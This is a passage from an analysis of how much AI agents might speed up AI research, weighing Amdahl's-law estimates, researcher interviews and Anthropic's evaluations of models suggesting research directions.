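When experiments take little work, researchers can also choose better directions, because they can briefly try several and get some evidence before committing to one. The people Forethought interviewed disagreed about how much these choices could improve. One thought that the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest, and that abundant AI labour might find more of the valuable ones. Another thought competent researchers already choose nearly as well as the noise in their data allows.

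### What researchers learn by writing the code

Amdahl's law assumes that a researcher loses nothing by handing over an hour of coding. Owen's interviewee P8 disagreed, partly because keeping track of the decisions you make while coding helps you find the cause when something goes wrong later.

Scoring code for a refusal test is an example of what P8 meant. Whoever writes it has to decide how to handle a reply that refuses and then half complies, one that stops in the middle, and one that makes no sense, and each decision changes the score. A researcher who delegated the code may not know there was anything to decide. If they then need 15 hours to learn what coding would have taught them, the speed-ups fall from 1.8x and 3.1x to 1.4x and 2.1x.

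One reply is that most implementation is routine. Downloading a dataset, resuming an interrupted run or adjusting a plot gives a researcher little insight into a model. A researcher can delegate that work and either inspect or handwrite the parts where a decision could change the conclusion. If the handwritten parts make up a fifth of the original engineering hours, the speed-ups are 1.6x and 2.2x.

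Research mentors already work much like this, interpreting experiments that their juniors coded. But a mentor can ask the junior why the code does what it does. Another of Owen's interviewees, P2, found AI explanations weaker than a human engineer's and less connected to the code's original purpose. That was in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since.

Knowing in advance which parts matter is harder. The missing chat template in the earlier example was a routine setting, and a researcher who read only the scoring code would not have found it. Delegating the routine parts is therefore safer when the researcher also tests the whole experiment on cases with a known answer. Keeping a record of what the agents did also helps. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an employee describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

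### If agents also choose and interpret

These calculations all assume that automation saves no time outside engineering, which is probably too pessimistic because agents already read transcripts, suggest hypotheses and draft reports. If agents make engineering ten times as fast and everything else twice as fast, research speeds up 3.3x for someone who spent 50% of their time on engineering and 5x for someone who spent 75%. Both gain more than they would if engineering took no time and everything else stayed the same.

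There is some evidence that models are getting better at choosing what to do next. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers, working with Claude Code on an open-ended problem, had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model, given the session's outcome, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 as better in 51% of cases, and the one from Mythos Preview as better in 64%.

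Anthropic had picked moments when the person could have done better. In 127 other moments, when the person's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher could still benefit from asking a model for a second opinion, but would have to know when to ignore it.

Outside testers also gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to think of, build and test what Mythos Preview found. The problem was well defined and gave quick feedback, like the one in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment.

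Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that people will increasingly spend their time on the small part of the work that sets direction. If that part took 5% of the original hours and agents did everything else almost instantly, research would go at most 20 times faster. If it took 15%, the share that the researcher in the 2022 survey reported spending on ideas, the limit would be 6.7 times. Neither figure accounts for limits on compute or the time needed to check the agents' work.

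So far, the larger claims have tended to prove overstated when examined. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some Anthropic staff reported that it had made major research contributions on its own. The company followed up each report and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.
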